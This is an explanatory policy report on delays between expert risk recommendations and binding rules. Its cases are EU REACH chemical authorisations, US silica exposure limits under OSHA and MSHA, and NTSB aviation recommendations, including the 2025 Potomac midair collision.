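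These delays weaken the protection that a reader might infer from the 74%. Suppose RAC finds a plating workshop's ventilation inadequate and proposes a better system, and the Commission eventually adopts the proposal word for word. Because the workshop applied on time, it may lawfully run the old ventilation after the sunset date while officials draft the decision and member states discuss it. Deubner and colleagues would still count this case as an unchanged adoption.

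The delay may give companies a reason to submit weak applications. ECHA's first check establishes only whether, in the Commission's words, "all the boxes have been ticked". A company with little evidence can therefore pass it and keep using the substance while officials try to resolve their doubts. The Ombudsman identified no company that had done this deliberately, but said that it could not be ruled out. In some of the 12 files, serious doubts about the evidence had persisted instead of leading to an early refusal.

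In October 2024 O'Reilly found maladministration and recommended that the Commission review its internal procedures, hold applicants to their burden of proof, promptly dismiss applications with insufficient information, and publish fuller records of REACH Committee meetings.

### The Commission's defence

The Commission admitted the delays but said their causes were largely outside its control. It had received more applications than expected after the EU listed substances used across many industries. Applications for chromium compounds alone make up nearly half the total and cover thousands of users. Two Commission departments share responsibility for each file and have to check that the committees have treated similar applicants alike. The Commission had also put all pending files on hold until the two court judgments, then had to reassess them under the stricter reading of the law. Disagreements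 among member states took up further time, as did several resolutions in which the European Parliament asked the Commission to withdraw drafts.

It also objected to the proposal for quick refusals, because RAC and SEAC had given a favourable opinion in almost every case and a company refused after such an opinion would probably sue. This is a serious difficulty, because the courts require good evidence for departing from an opinion. But the courts had also ruled that the applicant bears the risk of failing to prove its case, and that the Commission may accept only negligible uncertainty.

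Teresa Anjinho, who had succeeded O'Reilly, closed the inquiry on 27 June 2025 and upheld the finding of maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, the Commission's explanations may account for part of the delay but do not excuse it. She considered the three-month limit feasible because the Commission starts from comprehensive opinions. She was also concerned that the Commission sought member states' views before finishing its drafts, which may lengthen the process and hide from the public who is responsible for the delay.

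Her strongest point is about how the Commission organises its own work. The Commission cannot control how many companies apply or how member states vote, but it can decide how its two departments share the work, and it did not address this in its reply. The Commission has a better case on the backlog. The average of 14.5 months includes files that it froze because of the litigation, so a new application may now move faster, although the published figures do not show whether it does.

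The Commission had a duty to respond to the Ombudsman's own recommendations, but it did not address the one on internal procedures. It accepted the one on meeting records, partly accepted the one on the burden of proof, and did not accept the one on prompt dismissal.

The Commission offered a different remedy: using authorisation less. It said it now preferred restrictions, because they apply to everyone and require no applications, and was more cautious about adding substances to the Authorisation List. Anjinho objected that the Commission should not avoid the list for administrative convenience.

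### Whether companies obey the conditions

Deubner and colleagues did not study enforcement. They assumed that companies comply with their authorisations because the conditions are mandatory. National inspectors checked compliance in 2021, in a joint project in 28 European countries. ECHA's *REF-9 project report on enforcement of compliance with REACH authorisation obligations* (2023) analyses 502 of their inspections, each covering one substance at one company. The inspectors found at least one breach in 203 of these inspections, or 40%.

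The 40% includes failures of paperwork, such as not notifying ECHA of a use. Only 3% of inspections found a company supplying or using a substance with no authorisation, pending application or exemption. The better test of whether recommended controls reach the workplace is how often companies break the terms of an authorisation. Most of the inspected companies were "downstream users", which rely on an authorisation that a supplier higher up the chain has obtained. The inspectors found these breach rates among them:

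| Requirement | Downstream users in breach |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions and risk management measures | 20% |
| Protective equipment | 17% |
| Additional conditions in the authorisation decision | 17% |
| Monitoring | 30% |

The additional conditions most closely match what RAC and SEAC propose, because they go beyond the safeguards in the company's own application. About one downstream user in six was breaking them. The breach rate was higher, about 30%, among companies that held their own authorisations, though inspectors checked only 38 such uses. The committees propose monitoring more often than any other measure, and it had the highest breach rate among downstream users.

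Many of the companies in breach may not have known the rules. In 35% of inspections of authorised substances, the company received information about the permitted uses, safeguards or monitoring only after an inspector intervened. Suppliers are supposed to pass these terms on in a safety data sheet, which they must update without delay once the Commission grants an authorisation, but they often left the terms out or explained them badly. ECHA also had not published comprehensive guidance for suppliers and users. The project report recommended that ECHA do so, and that the Commission state in each decision who is responsible for each condition.

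Enforcement was mostly mild. By the time they reported, authorities had taken 254 measures over the 203 inspections that found breaches, including 111 written warnings or other written advice, 62 administrative orders and 17 fines. They had also referred ten cases for possible prosecution. Follow-up was still going on in 72% of the cases, so some penalties may have come later.

These rates do not describe the whole European market, because countries carried out different numbers of inspections and chose companies relevant to the project. The timing probably made the results worse, since several large authorisations for chromium trioxide had taken effect only in December 2020. But inspectors may have missed breaches, because many lacked the knowledge to check workplace safety and environmental requirements. Still, the results show that full compliance is a poor assumption.

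Compliance with restrictions looks better. The European Environment Agency reports that 82% of the products in one inspection project met the REACH restrictions that inspectors checked. Of products made in the EU or neighbouring countries in its single market, 10% were in breach, compared with 39% of products whose origin inspectors could not identify. A later project covering several chemical laws also found 18% of products in breach. In that project, 38% of paint strippers containing dichloromethane, a solvent the American EPA calls methylene chloride, were in breach.

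The 18% is the share of products that failed a specific limit, and the 40% is the share of inspections that found a breach of any of several duties, so the figures do not show that restrictions are twice as effective as authorisations. A restriction is often easier to check, because a laboratory can test a toy for a banned plasticiser, while an inspector checking an authorisation has to visit the workplace and compare it with a long document. This is a practical reason to prefer restrictions, as the Commission does, but not to leave dangerous uses uncontrolled until it adopts one.

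### The revision that the Commission dropped

The Commission had planned to deal with many of these problems by rewriting REACH. It announced the revision in its 2020 chemicals strategy, then postponed it several times. According to El HuffPost's *La Comisión Europea entierra la reforma de los químicos peligrosos*, the plans included regulating whole groups of substances and taking account of people's combined exposure to several chemicals. In its January 2025 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited the coming revision as part of its response to the delays. The Ombudsman considered the revision's effects too uncertain for this to be a satisfactory answer.

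On 26 September 2025 the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the evidence behind its proposals, rejected the first version of the plan to revise REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. Some member states pressed for the revision the following month, and the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told them there was no timeline, according to Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation*. Others, notably Germany, wanted the Commission to leave the law unchanged. On 27 April 2026 Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not present a proposal, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

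Roswall argued that industry needed certainty and predictability, and that reopening the law would not help. *EU REACH regulation* (Ranger, 2026) reports that the German chemical industry association welcomed the decision and argued that REACH was already among the strictest chemical laws in the world. Critics saw the influence of lobbying. El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026) cites Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, which estimates that large chemical companies and their associations declare about €46.5 million a year in lobbying costs, around 60% more than in 2020. The spending shows how much the industry cared about EU policy, but does not establish whether lobbying changed the decision.

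REACH remains in force, including the three-month deadline. The Commission now plans to simplify it by amending its technical annexes, which requires a vote by member state representatives but not a new law passed by Parliament. It has also promised better enforcement at borders and in shops. Amending the annexes can bring important changes, such as stricter data requirements for chemicals made in small quantities, but the Commission no longer appears to be considering a reform of the authorisation procedure. Around September 2026 it was still unclear which amendments would go ahead, according to National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*.

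Two related laws have progressed further. In November 2026 EU ministers approved simpler rules on chemical labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety*. These rules do not change how the Commission decides on authorisations. National Law Review reports that negotiators also reached a provisional deal in 2026 on a separate regulation for ECHA, which is meant to give RAC and SEAC the experts they need. More experts could shorten the wait for an opinion but would do little to reduce the 14.5 months, which the Ombudsman counted from the day the Commission received the opinion.

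## United States workplaces: exposure limits recommended in 1974 and adopted in 2016

Unlike REACH, American workplace law sets no general deadline for regulators to act on a risk assessor's advice. A recommended limit on exposure to silica dust took 42 years to become binding.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created two agencies in different departments. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), now part of the health department, researches hazards and recommends exposure limits. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, sets the limits that employers must obey. OSHA is responsible for about 130 million workers at more than 8 million worksites, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Act gives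 OSHA broad discretion over which hazards to address and when. It imposes no duty to respond to NIOSH like the one in American air safety.

### Silica, from recommendation to rule

Crystalline silica is a mineral found in sand, stone and concrete. Workers who cut, grind or drill these materials breathe in its dust, which can cause lung cancer, kidney disease and silicosis, an incurable lung disease. OSHA adopted its first silica limits in 1971, when the Act required it to take over existing federal standards without the usual procedures. Those limits originated in a 1929 study of granite cutters in Vermont. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* (2018), the study recommended a level that employers could reach with affordable ventilation, and a review of the study noted that this level had not been found to prevent silicosis.

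In 1974 NIOSH recommended an exposure limit for respirable crystalline silica of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³), averaged over a ten-hour working day. It also recommended that employers measure exposure and monitor workers' health, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *OSHA Amends Existing Standards for Occupational Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica*. OSHA asked for public comment on the recommendation that year but did not follow up with a proposal.

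The size of the gap depended on the form of silica and the industry. OSHA wrote its old limits as formulas, so the figures given here for those limits are the agency's approximate conversions, in µg/m³ averaged over eight hours.

| Mineral and workplace | NIOSH recommendation (1974) | OSHA limit before the 2016 rule | OSHA limit under the 2016 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz, general industry | 50 | 100 | 50 |
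| Quartz, construction and shipyards | 50 | 250 | 50 |
| Cristobalite, all industries | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Tridymite, all industries | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The legal limit for the two rarer minerals already matched the recommended one. But most of the workers at risk were in construction, where the legal limit for quartz, the most common form, was five times the recommended limit.

OSHA tried to lower the construction limit in 1992, but a court decision that year on a different rule ended the attempt. The timeline *Status of Regulatory Efforts* lists the later steps. OSHA began a special programme on silica in 1996 and put a new standard on its regulatory agenda in 1997. It met employers, unions and others in 1999 and 2000, and sent a draft to a panel on small businesses in 2003. Ten years later it published the formal proposal, *Occupational Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica* (2013), and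 it issued the final rule in March 2016.

The rule sets the limit at 50 µg/m³. It requires employers to assess exposure that may reach 25 µg/m³ and to offer regular medical examinations to workers whose exposure is high enough. A construction firm is exempt from the limit and from measuring dust if it follows a list of approved methods, such as using a saw that continuously feeds water to the blade. Construction firms had to comply from September 2017 and most other employers from June 2018. Companies that use silica sand in hydraulic fracturing had until June 2021 to install dust controls.

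OSHA estimated that more than 2.3 million workers might breathe silica dust at work, over 2 million of them in construction. It expected the rule to prevent 642 deaths a year: 325 from silicosis and similar lung diseases, 193 from kidney disease and 124 from lung cancer. Multiplying 642 by the 42 years of delay would not reliably estimate the total deaths, because the workforce and its exposure changed during those years. The annual estimate may also be too high for the present. In its 2013 proposal, OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 688 deaths a year if every employer complied, but the European inspections suggest that many do not.

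### What OSHA has to prove

NIOSH can recommend a limit based on its research. To impose the same limit, OSHA must show that the existing risk is significant and that employers can feasibly reduce it, with enough evidence for both findings to survive a court challenge.

The requirement of significant risk comes from a 1980 Supreme Court decision on benzene, an industrial chemical. OSHA had set a stricter limit without determining that benzene posed a significant risk to workers under the existing limit, and the court struck the new limit down. OSHA did not issue another permanent benzene standard until 1987.

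The court did not say how large a significant risk must be. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, quotes the court as saying that the requirement is not a "mathematical straightjacket" and that significance depends largely on policy. OSHA must therefore prove how large the risk is, but can use judgment in deciding whether it is too large. OSHA now generally carries out a quantitative risk assessment for every health standard. Officials told GAO that the benzene decision had in effect required medical and scientific certainty, which is more than the quoted passage requires.

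OSHA must examine the technological and economic **feasibility** of a limit separately for each industry. To find out whether employers can install the necessary controls, it often has to visit workplaces, whose owners can refuse. A limit is economically feasible if the industry as a whole can remain profitable and competitive in the long run. For silica, OSHA provisionally found in 2013 that employers could meet the limit with dust controls alone in 10 of the 12 construction activities it studied, and that workers in the other two might also need respirators.

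The courts do not allow OSHA to choose a health limit by weighing costs against benefits, so the agency has less freedom to consider costs than the decision-maker described in the Red Book. OSHA calculated that the benefits of the silica rule would be more than eight times its costs, but published the comparison for information only.

The Act also tells courts to uphold an OSHA standard only if substantial evidence in the whole record supports it. Most federal agencies face an easier test, under which a court asks whether the rule is arbitrary or capricious.

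These tests can produce a gap even when both agencies do their work well, because NIOSH may recommend a limit that an industry cannot meet. This explains little of the silica gap in 2016, since OSHA found NIOSH's limit broadly feasible and adopted it. It may explain more of the gap in 1974, when dust controls were less advanced.

The Act also lets OSHA issue an emergency standard at once if workers face grave danger, but OSHA has to replace it with a permanent one within six months. OSHA used this power nine times between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down all or part of five of those standards. In the last case, OSHA estimated that a lower asbestos limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths from six months of exposure. The court considered the projection too uncertain, and as of 2012 OSHA had not used the power again.

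### Hundreds of limits in one rule

By the late 1980s most of OSHA's exposure limits, like those for silica, were about twenty years old. OSHA tried to update them with a single rule, issued in January 1989, that covered 428 air contaminants and lowered the limits for 212.

A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 1992. It held that OSHA had to show, for each substance, that existing exposure posed a significant risk and that the new limit reduced the risk as far as feasible. OSHA had not adequately shown either. The limits returned to their 1971 levels, and OSHA's plan to cut the quartz limit in construction from 250 to 100 µg/m³ lapsed.

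Labor Department officials told GAO that the decision had discouraged them from combining many standards in one rule. OSHA issued 23 significant health standards between 1981 and 2010. At that pace, issuing 212 standards separately would take more than 270 years.

Some experts want Congress to let OSHA revise a group of old limits together, based on limits that industry bodies or professional associations have already agreed on. But those bodies do not have to meet the same scientific requirements as OSHA. OSHA would either have to check the evidence itself, which would take up much of the time saved, or impose limits that nobody had properly tested.

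### How long OSHA takes

For its 2012 study, GAO examined all 58 significant safety and health standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. The standards took an average of 93 months (almost eight years) from the first public sign of work to the final rule, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that the study's director, Revae Moran, told a Senate committee that a quarter took ten years or more.

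The average understates the delay between a recommendation and a rule. GAO counts from when OSHA announces that it is working on a standard, which may be years after NIOSH recommends one. It also leaves out standards that OSHA had not finished, including the one for silica, which by 2012 had been on OSHA's agenda for 15 years.

The officials and outside experts GAO interviewed about the causes most often named the procedures that Congress and presidents had added since 1980, changes in priorities, and the strict test in court. A small-business panel, for example, adds about eight months. The political appointees who run OSHA serve for about three years, and each tends to bring new priorities. In the late 1990s OSHA assigned nearly 50 full-time staff, instead of the usual five, to a rule on injuries from repetitive or strenuous work. Other standards had to wait, and Congress later cancelled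 the injury rule.

This evidence shows what insiders believe, and GAO could not determine how much each cause contributed. According to Safety+Health's *A delayed process*, Moran said changes in priority were not documented anywhere, and she could not explain why a scaffolding standard had taken 19 years.

Deadlines appear to speed up OSHA's standard-setting. Congress or the courts set deadlines for nine of the 58 standards, and these took 55 months on average. The other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. But Congress excused OSHA from some procedures for at least three of the nine, and in one case OSHA was already well into the work when Congress set the deadline, so the deadlines cannot account for the whole difference.

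GAO's one recommendation was that OSHA and NIOSH agree on a formal way of working together. The two agencies had sometimes assessed the same hazard separately, as they did for hexavalent chromium. Both accepted the recommendation. OSHA officials thought that sharing risk assessments could save several months per standard, a modest reduction from the average of 93 months it took to issue one.

### The case for strict tests

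An OSHA standard can cost employers a billion dollars a year, and some of the people GAO consulted defended the slow process as a deliberate way to balance protecting workers against burdening firms. One expert said that following the full procedure produces better standards with a clear and defensible basis. The 1989 rule on air contaminants lends this view some support, because OSHA completed it in 15 months, the fastest of the 58 standards, and a court then struck it down.

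The silica rule also shows the benefits of scrutiny. Employers' groups argued that OSHA had underestimated the cost, which a coalition of construction associations put at $4.9 billion a year. OSHA's estimate rose from $637 million in the proposal to just over $1 billion in the final rule, though part of the increase may come from adding hydraulic fracturing. The chemical industry's main association pointed out that annual silicosis deaths had fallen by nearly 90% between 1968 and 2010 under the old limits. OSHA had to respond, and it accepted as reasonable the government's explanation that many of the early deaths resulted from exposure before 1971 and that fewer people now worked in heavy industry. Employers and unions both challenged the rule in court, and the judges upheld it in December 2017. OSHA must follow the same procedures to revoke a standard, so they also protect sound rules from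 hasty repeal.

The weakness of this defence is that OSHA has to pass the tests only when it changes a limit. The 1971 silica limits never went through them, and the level those limits were based on had not been found to prevent silicosis. When the court threw out the 1989 rule for lack of evidence, hundreds of limits that had never gone through the tests came back into force. If the evidence for a new limit is uncertain, the old one stays, even if its own basis is poor. A federal advisory body on administrative procedure has recommended that Congress drop the substantial-evidence test from laws like this one, because it can be needlessly burdensome and courts apply it inconsistently.

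### The same limit for mines

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which regulates mines, has several advantages over OSHA. It deals with one industry, inspects every underground mine several times a year and faces only the easier arbitrary-or-capricious test in court. Yet it adopted the limit of 50 µg/m³ in April 2024, eight years after OSHA did and 50 years after NIOSH recommended it. The stricter test that OSHA faces in court therefore cannot be the only reason for slow adoption.

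The mine rule halved the limit. MSHA's *Final Rule* required coal mines to comply by April 2025 and other mines by April 2026. Industry groups sued, arguing among other things that MSHA had exceeded its powers and that the rule would cost too much. On 11 April 2025 a federal appeals court suspended the deadlines while it reviews the case. MSHA had taken "no position" on the request for a suspension, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The suspension was still in effect in April 2026, when MSHA indefinitely delayed related changes for mines other than coal mines, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Until the suspension ends, MSHA enforces the older standards.

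In November 2026 MSHA proposed a revision that would keep the limit but loosen the duties around it. WKYU's *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule* (2026) describes the main changes:

- Mines would test for silica as often as they judged necessary, instead of every quarter.
- MSHA would fine a mine only on the basis of its own samples, and only if a sample was at least 21% over the limit, or about 60 µg/m³.
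- Mines other than coal mines would no longer have to give new miners a medical examination.

MSHA estimates that less testing and fewer examinations would save mine operators $28.7 million a year. The Labor Department calls the changes practical and based on risk. The National Mining Association says it supports stricter silica limits and that the proposal seems to address many of its concerns. The 21% margin allows for measurement error, which is reasonable to consider before fining anyone. The larger problem is who takes the samples. The Appalachian Citizens' Law Center, an advocacy group, found that MSHA samples only half of active coal mines for silica, and that 17% of those it sampled were above the new limit (Sisk, *Black Lung Activists Hope That 'Reforms Are Imminent'*). Unless MSHA sampled more widely, the other half could exceed the limit without risking a fine. MSHA has scheduled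 a public hearing for 15 December 2026.

Meanwhile, miners are cutting through more sandstone to reach the remaining coal, and this releases more silica. According to KFF Health News' *Black Lung Disease Remains a Threat, but Federal Officials Delay Effort*, NIOSH reported in August 2026 that almost one in three of the long-serving underground miners it had tested in central Appalachia had black lung, a disease caused by coal and silica dust. The rate was one in five in 2018 and less than one in ten in 1999. These miners had worked underground for at least 25 years, so their illness reflects decades under the old limits much more than the suspension since 2025.

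### Cuts at NIOSH since 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration laid off close to 900 of NIOSH's 1,000 employees to shrink the federal workforce. It brought back 328 of them in May after lawsuits and political pressure, according to Cleanfax's *US Reverses Job Cuts at National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health*. It cancelled the remaining layoffs in January 2026. By then, some of the staff had retired or found other work, a union official in Cincinnati told WVXU (*NIOSH workers put on leave by Trump administration*, 2026). The Independent's *Hundreds of laid-off researchers at US workplace safety center are being reinstated* reported that officials did not know how many would return.

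The cuts affected regulation almost immediately. On 8 April 2025 MSHA paused enforcement of its silica rule, citing "unforeseen NIOSH restructuring" among its reasons, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA extends enforcement delay on silica rule*. NIOSH certifies the respirators that miners and other workers use, so a regulator may still depend on NIOSH after adopting its advice.

The effect on future recommendations is harder to judge. Hundreds of employees, including people who assess chemical hazards, were away for about nine months, but NIOSH is still publishing research, such as the black lung report of August 2026. Funding may matter more than the lost months. The employees' union said that the health secretary had proposed cutting NIOSH's budget by about 80%. But according to ISEA (2026), the trade association for safety equipment makers, Congress was working in January 2026 on a bill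 to fund the agency fully for the year.

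## Air safety in the United States: an investigator without power that is usually followed

OSHA took decades to act on NIOSH's silica recommendation, and no law required it to explain the delay. In transport, Congress does require a regulator to respond. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends controls to regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as well as to companies, states and trade bodies. It cannot impose these controls, but recipients have implemented 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the Board has closed since 1967, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

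### Why the Board is independent and cannot regulate

Congress created the Board in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation. In 1974 it separated the Board from the department, reasoning that an agency had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other to investigate properly. The department regulates transport and, through the FAA, runs air traffic control, so an accident may expose faults in the department's own work. The president nominates the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms.

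The same reasoning counts against letting the Board regulate. If it wrote the rules on aircraft equipment, it would later have to investigate crashes in which its own rules had failed. It can therefore only recommend and advocate, as the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* states. Because it does not regulate, the Board can ask for a control without first proving, as OSHA must, that an industry can afford it. Some recipients may refuse recommendations because of costs that the Board did not have to consider.

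### From recommendation to closure

The Board addresses each recommendation to a named organisation and asks for a specific action. In November 2016, it asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers under contract to use two midair collisions from 2015 as examples in controllers' training.

The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer a recommendation. The answer must state whether the department intends to adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, under the statute reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 1135. Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*. The Secretary must give a timetable for anything the department adopts and reasons for anything it refuses, according to PolicyRisk's *§1135 Secretary of Transportation's Responses to Safety Recommendations*. The legal duty covers only the department, but the Board asks every recipient to reply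 within 90 days, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent.

The Board lists a recommendation as "Open—Await Response" until it receives a reply. After a reply, it judges whether the action taken or planned is acceptable and records the status in a public database. Its staff follow up until they can close the recommendation, which "usually takes several years", according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. In 2025 they analysed 132 replies, held 62 meetings and made 138 follow-up calls and emails. Each year the Board must also explain to Congress why it closed any recommendation to the department with an unacceptable status, and include the department's account.

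All three tower companies changed their training, and the Board closed their files as acceptable in 2018 and 2019. The FAA said it had already given controllers other training on judgment and vigilance. The Board asked for the course material, received the last of it in 2022, and found that the material did not discuss the two collisions. The FAA wrote that it did not intend to add them. In May 2023, six and a half years after making the recommendation, the Board closed the FAA's file as unacceptable. The full exchange is in the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

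### What the 82% measures

The Board counts a recommendation as implemented if it closes the file as acceptable. That includes cases where the recipient did what the Board asked, did more, or took an alternative that the Board accepted. The implementation rate covers only closed recommendations.

In 2025 the Board closed 125 recommendations, 113 (90%) as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. Its website gives lower counts for the year, 67 and 9, but nearly the same percentage. The share was much lower for recommendations to the FAA, where 9 of 15 (60%) were closed as acceptable.

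| Recipient | Closed as acceptable in 2025 | Closed as unacceptable in 2025 | Open with an unacceptable response at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Other parts of the Department of Transportation | 8 | 0 | 26 |
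| Total | 36 | 7 | 197 |

Fifteen closures are too few to establish the FAA's adoption rate. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* covers 1,396 recommendations that the Board has sent the FAA since 2000. Nearly 25% of them were closed as unacceptable or replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. The FAA has therefore adopted at most about 75%, and fewer if some of the rest are still open.

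The official rate can overstate how often recommendations are followed, because it leaves out the cases in the last column of the table. If the Board considers a reply unacceptable but has not given up, the file stays open and does not count. The highway regulator had a perfect rate in 2025, while 62 recommendations to it remained open with unacceptable replies. Counting all 197 such open cases as failures would lower the rate over the Board's whole history only from 82% to about 81%. Adding the FAA's 60 open cases to its 15 closures would be unfair, because the open cases built up over many years and the closures come from a single year.

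The all-time figure is also a poor measure of how regulators behave now. Even if the Board had closed all 125 of its files in 2025 as unacceptable, the figure would have dropped by less than one percentage point.

Easy recommendations also raise the rate. In April 2026 the Board closed three recommendations to the manufacturer De Havilland Canada, made after a seaplane crash killed ten people. The company had told mechanics to replace a lock ring each time they took apart a component of the tail controls, warned operators about an unapproved seal, and clarified its manual. These changes may well save lives, but they cost far less than fitting new equipment to thousands of aircraft. The Board also counts each recipient separately, so its 2016 training recommendation counted as three successes and one failure, even though the failure was that of the FAA, the main employer of American controllers.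 The Board counts a recipient that takes ten years to act the same as one that takes a week.

Alternative actions are less of a problem, because the Board decides whether an alternative achieves the recommendation's purpose. For example, it did not accept the FAA's substitute training.

The duty to respond is probably not the main reason for the high rate. In 2025, 27 of 33 closures (82%) were acceptable for the Department of Transportation's agencies, which have the duty, compared with 86 of 92 (93%) for all other recipients, most of which have no such duty. Recommendations to manufacturers and local agencies may be easier to carry out. The duty does provide a dated record of who refused and why.

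### Seventeen years of advice on traffic displays

That record documents the FAA's long refusal to require equipment that shows pilots the positions of other aircraft. Most aircraft in busy American airspace must broadcast their position through a system called Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) Out. A receiver, ADS-B In, picks up other aircraft's broadcasts, shows them on a display and can sound an alert. In October 2007 the FAA proposed to require the transmitter but not the receiver, which it said was not needed for safety or efficiency. The Board replied in February 2008 that this was incorrect and that receivers would make "an immediate and substantial contribution to safety", especially near airports.

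Congress at first sided with the Board. A 2012 law told the FAA to begin writing a rule that would require ADS-B In at congested airports by 2020, but the FAA did not plan to finish the rule until 2022. Congress repealed the requirement in 2018, before the FAA had issued any regulation.

In 2019 two air tour planes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska. In May 2021 the Board responded by recommending ADS-B In with audible alerts for air tours in busy areas and for all charter and commuter flights. The FAA, which had a duty to respond, replied in July by asking for a meeting to clarify the recommendations, and later said that no meeting was necessary. It rejected the recommendations in June 2023, more than two years after the Board made them, saying its existing requirements were adequate. It gave the same answer on 6 November 2024.

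The 2021 recommendations did not cover scheduled airlines, so even full adoption would not have put a receiver in the airliner that crashed twelve weeks later. The most important advice for airliners was the 2008 letter, which was a comment on a proposed rule. The adoption rate counts only formal recommendations, so it would not reflect the FAA's decision to disregard the letter.

### The collision of January 2025

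On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines flight 5342 as the airliner approached Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have been about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. The collision happened at about 278 feet, and the Black Hawk's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low.

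The airliner's warning system announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact but did not give the other aircraft's location. It gave no instruction to climb or descend, because its designers had disabled those instructions at low altitude to avoid nuisance alarms. In the Board's simulation, an alert based on ADS-B In gave the helicopter's direction and distance 59 seconds and again 35 seconds before impact.

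The helicopter was not transmitting ADS-B Out. The Board concluded that this made no difference, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the airliner had no receiver. The helicopter pilots had tablets that could have warned them of the airliner 48 seconds before impact, but they were probably too busy to look, and they could not have heard an alert over the engine noise.

In its final report, adopted in January 2026, the Board names several causes, beginning with the FAA's placement of the route so close to a runway approach and its failure to review the route and act on recommendations. The Board also lists the failure to implement its own earlier advice on ADS-B In as a contributing factor, so it is judging a dispute in which it took part. Its simulation supports the finding on ADS-B In, but the report gives more weight to the route and to controllers' reliance on pilots to see and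 avoid each other.

The FAA had also failed to act on its own information. Its data showed that between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of an aeroplane 348 times. An FAA order required a yearly review of helicopter route charts, but the FAA could not document any for the Washington area. When investigators asked the airport's controllers about "threat and error management", the training that the FAA had offered in place of the Board's 2016 recommendation, none of them knew the term.

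### What the FAA and Congress have done since

The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport immediately after the accident. On 11 March 2025 the Board urgently recommended closing part of the route whenever aircraft were using the runway concerned. Three days later the FAA removed that part from its charts, and the Board recorded that the FAA had exceeded the recommendation.

The FAA also changed its position on ADS-B In. One of its officials told a Board hearing in 2025 that the agency now supported requiring receivers wherever transmitters were mandatory. The final report included this among its 50 recommendations, 33 of which were addressed to the FAA. In July 2026 the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the country was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps", according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026).

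The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, a bill requiring ADS-B In, in December 2025. The House voted on it in February 2026 under a fast-track procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, and it fell one vote short, at 264 to 133 (AVweb, *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act*). Representative Sam Graves, who opposed the bill, argued against a blanket mandate for one technology. The Board's simulations give his argument some support. In those simulations, a newer collision-avoidance system, modified to give instructions down to 300 feet, reduced the risk of a near-collision by more than 90%. But the Board asked the FAA to study whether this modification was feasible, whereas ADS-B receivers were already on sale.

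The House preferred a broader bill, the ALERT Act, which left more of the detail to the FAA. The Board opposed the first version because it did not fully implement the Board's recommendations, but supported an amended version in March 2026. The airline pilots' union still could not support the amended bill because it did not require a full ADS-B In system for airliners, according to AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act*. The House passed the bill in April by 396 to 10 (AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026)), and the two chambers then had to reconcile their bills.

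Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced a deal on 17 November 2026 that would require civil aircraft that have to carry ADS-B Out to carry ADS-B In as well, according to Salina Post's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026). The Senate's bill sets a deadline of 31 December 2031 and allows cheaper options, such as portable receivers, for light private aircraft, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026). If Congress keeps that date, the requirement will take full effect almost 24 years after the Board's letter.

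By early December, Congress had not passed the law, and negotiators had not settled the rules for military aircraft. The Army has postponed its plan to resume helicopter training near the airport, as AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reports.

### Is aviation a special case?

The Board may succeed because of its subject: a plane crash is public, and investigators can usually work out its cause from the wreckage and the flight recorders. Nobody can do the same for a worker who develops lung cancer twenty years after breathing chromium fumes. What happened at Reagan National partly supports this explanation. The FAA did not move the route after 348 close encounters in which nobody died, but closed it within weeks of a crash that killed 67 people.

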